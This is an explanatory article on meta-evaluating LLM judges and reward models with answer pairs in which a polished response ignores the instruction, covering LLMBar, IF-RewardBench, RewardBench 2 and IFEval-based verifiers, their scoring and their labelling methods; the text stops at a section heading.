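# Polished answers that ignore the instruction as tests of AI evaluators

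## What is tested when the better-looking answer ignores the instruction?

Developers use language models to grade the output of other language models, and researchers test these graders. One test is to give the grader an instruction and two answers, a plain one that follows the instruction and a better-written one that doesn't. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built the LLMBar benchmark largely from such pairs. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. One answer is a short statement that there was an independence referendum. The other is a fluent paragraph about Catalonia's location in northeastern Spain, its language, its economy and years of tension over secession, but it leaves out what happened that day. The short answer is therefore better, and a grader that picks the paragraph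 has rewarded detail instead of checking for an answer to the question.

### Judges and reward models

An evaluator is any model that scores or compares answers. A judge is an evaluator that outputs text indicating which answer is better or how good an answer is. Developers either prompt a general language model to do this or train one for it. A reward model is an evaluator that outputs a single number for each answer. It learns from preference data, which are records of which of two answers somebody chose.

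*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main formats for judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives an instruction and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer at a time, and the tester compares the scores afterwards. The number of pairings grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the tester changes the judge. In either format, the tester can also give the judge a reference answer to the same instruction as an aid.

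The wording of the judge's prompt matters too. A sample pairwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation for the judge to consider. The Catalonia paragraph has plenty of depth, and the list doesn't put answering the question first.

A reward model scores each answer separately. To turn two scores into a choice, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write as

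$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the instruction, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the answers, $W$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference in scores, so two points for good formatting cancel two points for doing the task.

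Developers rely on evaluators because human grading is slow and costly. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. At that level of agreement, a developer can run thousands of comparisons overnight and rank models by how often they win. Developers can also use the verdicts to pick the best of several candidate answers or to train a model, and *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists all three uses. In training, the evaluator supplies a reward, and the developer adjusts the model, called the policy, to earn a high one. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges are now used both to measure and to improve how well models follow instructions. An evaluator that favors polish can therefore distort both the ranking of today's models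 and the training of the next one.

### Adherence and surface quality

Adherence means doing what the instruction asks, including meeting every stated constraint. A constraint is one checkable requirement, such as a word limit or a required format. Surface quality covers tone, detail, length, fluency and formatting, whether or not the answer follows the instruction. An answer can have both. The Catalonia paragraph has only surface quality, so it is the off-instruction answer in its pair, and the short reply is the adherent answer.

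Suppose a user asks for three causes of the French Revolution, as bullet points, in fewer than forty words. A verifier, which is a program that checks whether an answer meets a constraint, can count the bullets and the words. It cannot easily tell whether the bullets name real causes. For that an evaluator may work through a checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions that somebody derives from the instruction and that the evaluator answers separately for each response. Wen and colleagues turn the replies into a score for response $y$:

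$$r_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

For each of the $n$ constraints, $j_k$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $k$ and 0 if it does not. Suppose a response gives three sound causes in three bullets but runs to two hundred words. It meets the constraints on number of items, real causes and bullets but fails the one on length, so it scores 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this constraint assessment. In overall assessment, the judge scores or compares whole answers without a checklist.

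In LLMBar, judges assess each answer as a whole. *RubricEval* (2026) criticizes such tests as too coarse to measure fine-grained judgment, and *MCJudgeBench* (2026) addresses this by testing judges on one constraint at a time. The criticism applies most to instructions with many constraints, where a judge can choose the right answer for a wrong reason. A checklist for the Catalonia question would have only one item, whether the answer reports what happened that day, so an overall assessment loses little detail.

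In ordinary data, adherence and surface quality tend to rise together, because a capable model usually writes well and does what the user asked, while a weak one often fails at both. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes surface features as partially informative about quality and correlated with one another, so a reward model has some reason to use them. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers had list-style formatting, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, so a program that only checked for lists would have matched the human label equally often on those pairs. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%, close to chance.

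In at least some datasets, length is a weaker signal than commonly assumed. In the data from *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers average about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940, a gap too small to decide many pairs. However, several weak cues can add up. Training can reward any attribute that predicts the labels, even one that does not track quality, as *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) observes.

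Such cues also influence models' choices more than people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. On average, the exaggerated feature correlated at +0.36 with reward-model choices and at −0.12 with human choices.

An evaluator that always picks the better-looking answer can pass an ordinary test. If the answer that follows the instruction is also the better-looking one in 80 of 100 pairs, the evaluator scores 80%, and nobody can tell from the score that it ignored the instructions. It scores zero on a test where the answer that ignores the instruction looks better in every pair.

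### How the test is scored

Meta-evaluation tests an evaluator on answers whose correct ranking is already known. The ranking that the testers treat as correct is called the gold label. For adversarial pairs, the gold label ranks the answer that follows the instruction higher.

Testers show a judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time, because many judges favor one position. When Zheng and colleagues gave Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, pairs of very similar answers, it favored the first answer in 75% of cases. Testing both orders yields two measures. Accuracy is the share of correct choices across both orders, and positional agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Random guessing gives 50% on each measure.

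Take ten pairs, and so twenty choices. The table gives four invented judges.

| Judge | Pairs right in both orders | Pairs wrong in both orders | Pairs where the choice changes | Accuracy | Positional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the instruction | 8 | 1 | 1 | 85% | 90% |
| Mostly follows polish | 2 | 7 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 0% |
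| Tosses a coin (on average) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |

The judge that follows polish makes five correct choices out of twenty, four on the two pairs it gets right and one on the pair where its verdict changes. A judge that guessed would get about ten, and reversing all of this judge's verdicts would give 75% accuracy. To score far below 50% over many pairs, a judge must detect a real difference between the answers and use it the wrong way round. Ten pairs are too few to be sure that this judge does so, since guessing would produce five or fewer correct choices about 2% of the time. Zheng and colleagues warn that high consistency may not mean high accuracy, and the two judges with 90% agreement in the table are nearly opposites.

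Real results show the same patterns. On one LLMBar subset of 134 pairs, Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, had an accuracy of 19.0% and a positional agreement of 87.3%. These figures imply that it consistently preferred the wrong answer, choosing it in both orders on 100 pairs. It chose correctly in both orders on 17 pairs and changed its choice on the other 17. ChatGPT did slightly worse, at 17.9%, but this is partly because Zeng and colleagues had used ChatGPT-based evaluators, and not Llama 2, to discard the easier candidate pairs. Falcon-180B-Chat, another open model of the time, was much less consistent. With a prompt that asked for an explanation before the verdict, it averaged 50.4% accuracy and 11.5% agreement on the adversarial pairs, which means that it changed its choice when the answers were swapped on nearly nine pairs in ten.

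Tan and colleagues count differently. They mark a choice as wrong if it changes when the answers are swapped, reasoning that such a judge is guessing or cannot reliably tell the answers apart. Under their rule, the polish-following judge in the table drops from 25% to 20%, and the coin drops from 50% to 25% because it must be right in both orders. A score of 40% would be below chance under LLMBar's count but above chance under theirs.

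Accuracy is the only figure needed for reward models, since they score each answer alone and presentation order cannot affect them. Judges that grade answers one at a time have a different problem, because they can produce ties. When Zeng and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a score from 0 to 9, it gave both answers the same score on 41% to 62% of pairs, depending on the subset and the prompt. Their results for GPT-4 count a tie as half right, so a judge that tied every pair would score 50%.

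### Whether users would prefer the richer answer

One objection is that people may like the longer, better-presented answer, so an evaluator that picks it would be serving them well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares what people say they value in AI responses with how they rate them, and finds that the response feature most strongly associated with ratings was length, which its survey had never asked about. An evaluator that ignored presentation altogether would miss part of what people reward.

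Tan and colleagues say a judge should first check whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then whether its style suits the reader. If a model is asked for the capital of Spain, they would rank the reply "1+1=2" below "Barcelona", because "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question, while "Barcelona" is a wrong answer to it. Style should decide only between responses that do equally well on the first two criteria.

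The benchmarks then keep pairs in which the instruction determines the better answer. For LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues discarded a pair in which the task was to write a yes-or-no question and the two answers asked about having lunch and attending a meeting. Both did the task, so the existing label reflected someone's taste. Wen and colleagues keep a pair only if one answer is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. They also drop pairs in which the worse answer has the better style or writing, which LLMBar deliberately includes. Their benchmark therefore tests whether a judge notices a violation when polish doesn't favor the worse answer.

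Zeng and colleagues had two experts independently choose which answer better followed the instruction in each of 80 sampled LLMBar pairs. The experts, co-authors who had not curated the pairs, agreed 94% of the time. Agreement was 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two earlier preference collections. The experts' high agreement is good evidence that one answer in these pairs clearly follows the instruction better, but it does not show which answers ordinary users would have picked if left to choose freely.

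The difference hardly matters for the Catalonia pair, because a reader who wanted background would still have to look up what happened that day. The objection is stronger when the violation is small. An account of the French Revolution that runs two words over a forty-word limit technically breaks the instruction, but many users would still choose it if it explained the causes far better.

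## How are these pairs built and labeled?

A tester has to know which answer in a pair is better before showing the pair to an evaluator. For most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, Zeng and colleagues used a worse answer written for a different but similar instruction, so they knew in advance it was unlikely to fit. Wen and colleagues instead collected several attempts at the same instruction and had people check each attempt against every constraint. The first method lets the tester make the worse answer more polished than the better one, while the second mostly keeps polish out of the comparison.

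### Where LLMBar's pairs come from

LLMBar has 419 pairs, 100 natural and 319 adversarial. For the natural ones, Zeng and colleagues sampled pairs from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², which merges 15 earlier preference datasets, and examined each by hand. They threw out a pair in which both answers refused, in nearly the same words, to hack into someone's Facebook account. They repaired others, including an AlpacaFarm pair whose instruction asked for the inverted form of "The trees were covered with snow." The first answer negated the sentence, and the second swapped its nouns to give "The snow was covered with trees," which AlpacaFarm had labeled the better answer. Because "invert" was ambiguous, Zeng and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced the second answer with "Covered with snow were the trees." The natural pairs are therefore cleaner than the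 data they came from, and a judge's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on pairs without a clear winner.

Zeng and colleagues drew the instructions for the adversarial pairs from three public datasets, Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. They wrote some pairs by hand. In the rest, the answer that follows the instruction usually came from a small instruction-tuned model, LLaMA-7B, or from the dataset itself. The four subsets differ in how the researchers obtained the other answer.

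| Subset | Pairs | Source of the off-instruction answer |
|---|---|---|
| NEIGHBOR | 134 | A stronger source's answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| GPTINST | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an instruction that GPT-4 altered |
| GPTOUT | 47 | GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answer to the real instruction |
| MANUAL | 46 | The researchers themselves |

NEIGHBOR, the largest subset, starts with a search. For an instruction $I$ from a dataset $D$, the researchers retrieve

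$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'')$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two instructions, which is close to 1 when they mean nearly the same thing. The formula picks the most similar instruction whose similarity is still below the threshold $\epsilon$. If the nearest three instructions have similarities of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.60, and $\epsilon$ is 0.9, the formula skips the first and picks the second. The first is probably a paraphrase whose answer would also suit $I$, while the third would give an answer so far off topic that almost any judge would reject it.

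LLaMA-7B then answers the real instruction. The answer to the neighboring instruction comes from the dataset. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the answers in Alpaca, people wrote those in OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT wrote those in ShareGPT. These sources are stronger than LLaMA-7B, so the off-instruction answer tends to be better written.

One of these pairs began with an Alpaca instruction to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The search returned a more general question, how to calculate the surface area of a cube. LLaMA-7B answered the original instruction with "144." Alpaca answered the general question by describing a method and giving the formula $6s^2$ for side length $s$. The pair passed an automatic filter that keeps difficult candidates. The researchers then checked it by hand and corrected "144" to "96," since $6 \times 4^2 = 96$. In the final pair, "96" is the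 adherent answer, and the explanation with the formula is the off-instruction one.

When the filter ran, neither answer yet gave the right number, and a judge could reasonably have preferred a correct formula to a wrong result. So the votes that let this pair into LLMBar are not evidence that ChatGPT would choose the formula over "96."

### Altered instructions and unhelpful answers

For GPTINST, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a new instruction close to the original, so that a correct answer to the new one would look right for the original but be wrong. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction. In one case, a user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and GPT-4 changed the phrase to "bigger fish to fry." ChatGPT explained the familiar idiom well, but the user had asked about a different phrase.

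GPT-4 mostly swapped a few words for related ones, so these instructions are less varied than NEIGHBOR's. Some swaps barely changed the meaning. For example, GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse over actions they see as immoral into one about why they feel guilt over behavior they believe is unethical. A good answer to either question would largely answer the other. Only a person reading the pairs can keep such cases out.

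For GPTOUT, the researchers used no second instruction and simply asked GPT-4 for a reply that looked correct but did not help. GPT-4 usually failed, giving either a correct answer or an obviously bad one. When the task was to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Zeng and colleagues kept 47 pairs. They acknowledge that a GPT-4 judge may have an unfair advantage in spotting the bad answers because GPT-4 wrote them.

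Some of the GPTOUT labels are also debatable. In one pair, the user says, "Make up a nickname for me." The answer labeled as off-instruction offers "Nickname," and the one labeled as following the instruction asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves. Zeng and colleagues reason that few people would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname and that a good one depends on knowing the person. However, the answer they prefer contains no nickname, so a strict reader could reverse the label.

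In the MANUAL subset, the label sometimes depends on knowledge of the world. In one pair, a user asks for a concrete and very detailed science project for a national high-school competition. One answer is a plan to develop an eco-friendly alternative to plastic water bottles. The other is a plan to build a time machine, with a more polished tone and better formatting. The second answer loses because nobody can build a time machine, although the instruction doesn't explicitly require the project to be possible. As with the correction from 144 to 96, correctness counts as part of following the instruction. A judge can therefore fail an LLMBar pair because it lacks a fact or makes an arithmetic mistake, even if it ignores polish.

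Zeng and colleagues also tried harder pairs outside the main set of 419. In one group, the instruction calls for an unhelpful answer, so a judge that looks for helpfulness will choose wrongly. In other groups, the instructions combine several wording requirements or involve two-digit addition in base 9.

### How the filter lowers ChatGPT's score

Before checking the adversarial candidates by hand, Zeng and colleagues ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both presentation orders, which gave eight votes per pair. They kept a pair only if at most four votes favored the answer that followed the instruction.

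This filter can lower ChatGPT's later score even if the remaining pairs are no harder for other judges. Suppose, as an invented example, that ChatGPT casts all eight votes correctly on 70 of 100 candidate pairs and all eight incorrectly on the other 30. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 70%, but the filter removes the 70 pairs it got right, so its accuracy on the remaining 30 is zero. A second judge that also gets 70% of the pool right, but whose mistakes are unrelated to ChatGPT's, would still score about 70% on those 30 pairs. If it made its mistakes on the same pairs as ChatGPT, it would also score zero.

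Real votes are less uniform than this. Still, at most half of the votes on any surviving candidate were right, so the average across survivors cannot exceed 50%. ChatGPT's published score could in principle be higher, because the researchers later edited some pairs and a new prompt can change its verdicts, but a score below chance was likely from the start.

Selection does not explain all the low scores. As described earlier, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored poorly on the NEIGHBOR subset, so the pairs that misled ChatGPT evidently misled at least one other model of the time. Both models could have favored the same surface features or had trouble parsing the same instructions.

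LLMBar's adversarial scores are also unsuitable as error rates for everyday use, because the filter removed the candidates that ChatGPT handled well. The set's difficulty is relative to the models of 2023. Wen and colleagues found that LLMBar is now close to saturation, meaning that the strongest judges get most of its pairs right, so it can no longer separate them well.

### How far the experts agreed

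Two experts judged the sample of 80 pairs and agreed on 18 of the 20 natural pairs (90%) and 57 of the 60 adversarial ones (95%). Agreement was lower for the earlier collections, at 63% and 66%. Zeng and colleagues also cite an average human accuracy of 71.7% for FairEval, another early test of judges.

The adversarial figure is convincing even with so few pairs, since the 95% confidence interval for 57 out of 60 is about 86% to 98%. For 18 out of 20 it is about 70% to 97%, so the natural pairs may be only slightly clearer than the older data. Part of the gap also arises because the LLMBar experts judged which answer better followed the instruction, whereas the older labels often recorded which answer somebody liked more. People can agree on whether a reply contains the surface area of a cube and still disagree about which of two correct replies reads better.

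### Pairs without a lure

If two different models write the answers in a pair, the answers may differ in many ways besides how well they follow the instruction. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, notes that such pairs are hard to label because it isn't clear in advance whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than a good answer that misses it. In its instruction-following part, a single model therefore writes all the answers to each prompt. The benchmark also leaves out constraints that badly damage the writing, such as a rule that every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet.

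Wen and colleagues also used only one model to answer each instruction in IF-RewardBench, though sixteen models contributed responses overall. They started with about 24,600 instructions, which came from existing benchmarks, real applications and a language model that added constraints to simpler requests. The final set has 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses.

Language models drafted the checklists, and people corrected them. Wen and colleagues used the source benchmark's program to check constraints where one existed. Otherwise, two student annotators judged each response independently, and a third person reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the remaining cases. The annotators initially agreed 92% of the time, but responses met about three quarters of the constraints, so two people who nearly always answered "yes" would also agree often. Cohen's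 kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67 at this stage. In a later round of cross-checking, kappa between the annotators and the final judgments reached 0.87.

The researchers then turned these judgments into pairs. If $j_{vk}$ is response $v$'s mark of 1 or 0 on constraint $k$, response $v$ ranks above response $u$ only if

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \ \text{ for every } k \quad\text{and}\quad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

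Economists call this Pareto dominance. Take three invented responses to the earlier request about the French Revolution.

| Response | Three causes | Bullet points | Under forty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | No | Yes |

A ranks above B because it meets every constraint B meets and also uses bullet points. A and C don't form a pair, even though A meets two constraints and C meets only one, because C is within the word limit and A is not. Ranking them would mean deciding how much the word limit matters compared with bullet points and the number of causes. Under the rule, nobody has to make that decision.

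Two annotators checked each resulting pair and kept it only if both found the ranking correct and clear. They looked for pairs in which the lower-ranked response was better written, pairs in which the two responses differed a lot in style or format, and pairs in which both broke the same constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly. They kept 71.2% of the pairs, or 9,145.

The annotators removed pairs with significant differences in style, which takes away most of the surface appeal that LLMBar adds to the worse response. Smaller differences can remain. The higher-ranked responses average 1,276 characters and the lower-ranked ones 1,248. The higher-ranked response is longer in 49.35% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the longer response would do no better than chance.

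A lure can also arise by accident. A response that breaks a word limit is usually longer than one that keeps to it, even when the same model wrote both. Equal average lengths across the benchmark don't rule this out, because other pairs can offset the difference. For example, a response that omits a required section is often shorter than one that includes it.

Other recent tests also don't deliberately make the wrong answer appealing. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduces FollowBenchEval, which has 205 pairs. In each pair, the same small model wrote both answers, but only one answer meets all the constraints. Using a single model is meant to keep the style consistent, so that a judge can't rely on superficial differences.

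Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, automated nearly the whole process with GPT-4o. They took 500 short instructions from OpenAssistant and had GPT-4o add three to five constraints to each, covering content, style, length, keywords or format, in one or two sentences rather than a list. GPT-4o then removed instructions that contradicted themselves, leaving 444, and wrote eight answers to each. An automated check chose one answer that met every constraint and one that didn't. The rejected answer breaks one constraint in 264 pairs, two in 133, and three or more in 47.

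Peng and colleagues open their paper with the concern that reward models may prefer a longer, better-styled answer that ignores the instruction. Their benchmark, IFBench, doesn't deliberately create that situation, since the same model wrote both answers under the same settings. A separate test of how well models follow instructions is also called IFBench.

Two answers written by the same model can still differ in style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), whose pairs differ in whether they meet a particular user's requirements, checks for this directly. One check tests whether a classifier that sees only stylistic features can tell the better answers from the worse ones. Another has reward models judge the pairs again after paraphrasing, to see whether their preferences change. If the classifier succeeded or the preferences changed, an evaluator could score well by recognizing a writing pattern,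 without reading the requirements.

### Newer ways to add a lure

Several newer sets add surface appeal to the worse answer, but that answer is usually worse because it is incorrect, not because it ignores the instruction. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), RM-Bench has three versions of every right and wrong answer: plain, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting. Combining them gives nine pairings. The Hard split contains the three pairings in which the wrong answer has the richer style, and the Normal split contains the three in which the styles match.

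The Normal and Hard splits have the same underlying answers, so a tester can compare an evaluator's accuracy on the two and estimate how much of its error comes from style. This is harder with LLMBar, which has no plain version of the Catalonia paragraph. A wrong choice there could come from a preference for detail or from a failure to understand the question.

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) build their pairs from existing data. For each of 12 biases in their JudgeBiasBench, they sample 500 pairs with human preference labels and add features such as confident wording, attractive formatting or references to authorities. In one example, an invented book on numbers is cited to support the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. They use a strong language model to remove pairs in which the changes have reversed the correct ranking. When they measure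 bias, they count only the pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the change, so a judge's inability to compare the two numbers isn't treated as bias.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) modifies answer pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues. In one version, GPT-4o polishes both answers separately, which should leave their relative style about the same. In another, it makes only the rejected answer roughly half again as long by repeating and restating points without adding facts. The second version is closer to LLMBar, although padding is a fairly crude way to mislead an evaluator and could make an answer less pleasant to read.

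Some sets test whether judges favor a style when neither answer is worse. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes 50 pairs in which one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and 50 in which one answer uses Markdown and the other plain prose. An unbiased judge should call each of these pairs a tie. Another 25 pairs compare a complete answer with one that a program cut short, to detect judges that prefer short answers even when they are incomplete.

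Arena-StyleConflict, one of the test sets in *BiasReducer* (2026), uses human votes on chatbot answers and selects pairs in which style and preference conflict. Its labels are the voters' preferences, which can reflect accuracy, tone or anything else the voters cared about.

None of these newer sets is built around polished answers that break a stated constraint, and LLMBar remains the closest match. A tester could combine the methods by taking pairs from IF-RewardBench, polishing only the worse response and asking people to confirm that it still breaks the same constraint. The labels would then be open to the earlier objection that a small violation may not make an otherwise much better answer the worse one.

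Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found this problem in existing benchmarks. They collected the choices of 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test judges or reward models. For each item $i$, they modeled the chance that model $m$ agrees with the gold label as

$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

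The model's overall ability is $\theta_m$, the item's difficulty is $b_i$, and $a_i$ sets how sharply agreement with the gold label changes with ability. Agreement moves from $c_i$ for very weak models to $d_i$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$. If the second fits better, stronger models tend to reject the gold label, so the label may be wrong. A panel of strong models judged the label wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items.

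The most common cause was a rule that assigned the label automatically. In many such cases, the chosen answer met a surface constraint while the rejected one better served the purpose of the request. RM-Bench supplied many examples because it pairs a chosen answer that was forced to be brief with a detailed one containing a planted flaw. If the flaw is small, the detailed answer may be more useful.

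This method is harder to apply to pairs with a deliberate lure. If strong models disagree with the label on such a pair, the label may be wrong, or the lure may have misled the models. The panel that checks the flagged items also consists of language models, which may favor polished answers too. A person still has to read the instruction and both answers to tell which explanation is right.

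## Can a program supply the labels?

A program can replace the person who labels the pairs when the instruction's constraint involves counting or matching text. A model writes several answers to the instruction, and the program checks whether each one meets the constraint. The tester then pairs an answer that passes with one that fails, and the gold label marks the passing answer as better.

Suppose the instruction is to explain why the sky is blue in no more than 50 words, and two of the answers have 48 and 130 words. The verifier splits each answer at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with 50. It returns 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so the 48-word answer is labeled the better of the pair. The label would be the same even if the longer answer explained very well how air scatters light and the shorter one wrongly blamed reflection from the sea.

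The method produces a pair only if the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If each answer passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ answers include at least one of each kind is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

A model that passes 90% of the time has about a 57% chance of failing at least once in eight answers and a 97% chance in 32. Finding a failure therefore takes more samples from models that follow instructions well, but checking the answers with a program costs almost nothing. By comparison, Wen and colleagues spent about $15,000 on IF-RewardBench, which relied heavily on human annotators.

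### IFEval

Many of the constraints in these tests go back to IFEval, a benchmark for models that write answers. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defined 25 types of constraint that a short program can check. Some set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid a keyword, require the whole answer to be in capital letters or in JSON (a structured data format), or ban commas.

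IFEval has 541 prompts. The researchers began with simple requests, such as "write an essay," and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. They used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations and to rephrase the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Even simple checks can fail. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake," a model may put the last sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark the bold text then prevent an exact match, although most readers would accept the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score beside the strict one. The loose check runs the verifier on eight versions of the answer. One is unchanged, and the others remove the asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. If $v(y,c)$ is 1 when answer $y$ passes the strict check for constraint $c$, and $T_t$ is the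 $t$-th way of editing the answer, then

$$v_{\text{loose}}(y,c) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v\big(T_t(y),c\big)$$

The loose check passes an answer if any version of it passes. This allows an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass answers that break the constraint. Suppose the 130-word answer about the sky consists of a 45-word paragraph followed by an 85-word one, each on a single line. Removing the last line leaves 45 words, which is within the 50-word limit. A tester who used the loose check would then have two passing answers instead of a pair in which only one passes.

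In the original results, the choice between the strict and loose checks rarely mattered for a strong model. GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one, a difference of 13 prompts out of 541. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 43.1% and 47.0%.

### From IFEval to pairs for evaluators

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses IFEval's verifiers to test evaluators. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is training with a reward model. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), also covers mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

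For the instruction-following part, the researchers had four models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each write 32 answers to each of 500 prompts chosen at random from the 541 in IFEval. They discarded a set of 32 if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers passed, then drew 128 of the remaining sets per model, or 512 in total. Some instructions may appear more than once because all four models drew on the same 541 prompts. From each set, the researchers sampled five pairs of one passing and one failing answer, which gives 2,560 pairs.

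In 2024, the best evaluator on these pairs was a reward model called InternLM2-7B-Reward, which chose correctly 64% of the time. Claude 3.5, prompted as a judge, scored 58%, although it reached 86% on the mathematics pairs with the same prompt. The scores on these pairs are low, given that the pairs weren't designed to mislead the evaluator. One likely reason is that both answers come from the same model and may differ in little besides whether they meet the constraint.

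Frick and colleagues also report results for a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, whose name suggests it prefers the longer answer. It scored 52% on the IFEval instruction-following pairs, so preferring length barely helped or hurt overall. It scored 31% on the coding pairs, which suggests the wrong program was usually the longer one. A strong preference for length would therefore give an evaluator a low score on the coding pairs, but might go unnoticed on the IFEval pairs.

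Because the verifier has marked all 32 answers, a tester can also measure how well a reward model picks one answer from a larger group. If $S_K$ is a random group of $K$ answers, $g(s)$ is 1 when answer $s$ passes, and $\hat R(s)$ is the reward model's score, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s \in S_K}\hat R(s)\big)\Big]$$

If half of a large pool of answers pass, a reward model that chooses at random from a group of them will pick a passing answer half the time, whatever the group's size. A perfect reward model will pick one about 75% of the time from a group of two and 94% from a group of four, missing only when no answer in the group passes. A real reward model's success rate can rise with group size and then fall, because a larger group is more likely to include a failing answer that the reward model scores too highly.

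### Choosing one answer from four

The Precise IF (instruction following) part of *RewardBench 2* has 160 requests from real chatbot users. The researchers added a constraint to each request, such as answering without the letter u, and checked by hand that it suited the request. Each item has one answer that passes the verifier and three that fail, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The researchers also read every item to confirm that meeting the constraint had not made the answer worse in other ways.

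In the original 2025 results, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 66.3%. Among prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54.4% and Claude Opus 4 41.9%. Several of these evaluators did much better on Focus, another part of the benchmark, where the wrong answers respond to slightly altered instructions, much as in LLMBar. The Skywork model scored 98.4% there and Claude Opus 4 scored 86.2%. These evaluators are evidently better at detecting off-topic answers than at noticing a forbidden letter.

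Wen and colleagues later ran newer judges on the same items and on IFBench, the test from Peng and colleagues.

| Evaluator | Precise IF (chance 25%) | Peng and colleagues' IFBench (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 51.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 38.1% | 62.4% |

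The Skywork score on Precise IF is close to the original 66.3%, which suggests that both teams counted a success the same way, as picking the one passing answer out of four. Gemini 3 Flash scores about 13 points higher than the best original result. The table has no results for later models such as Claude Opus 5.

A score near 80% on this test implies a higher accuracy on individual pairs. A reward model gets an item right only if it scores the passing answer above all three failing ones. A model that gets 79% of items right gets all three comparisons right on those items and at most two right on each of the others, so its accuracy over all pairs is between 79% and 93%. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues, who compared benchmarks by pairwise accuracy, describe *RewardBench 2* as close to saturation even though the best judge in the table fails on a fifth of the items.

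### Two benchmarks called IFBench

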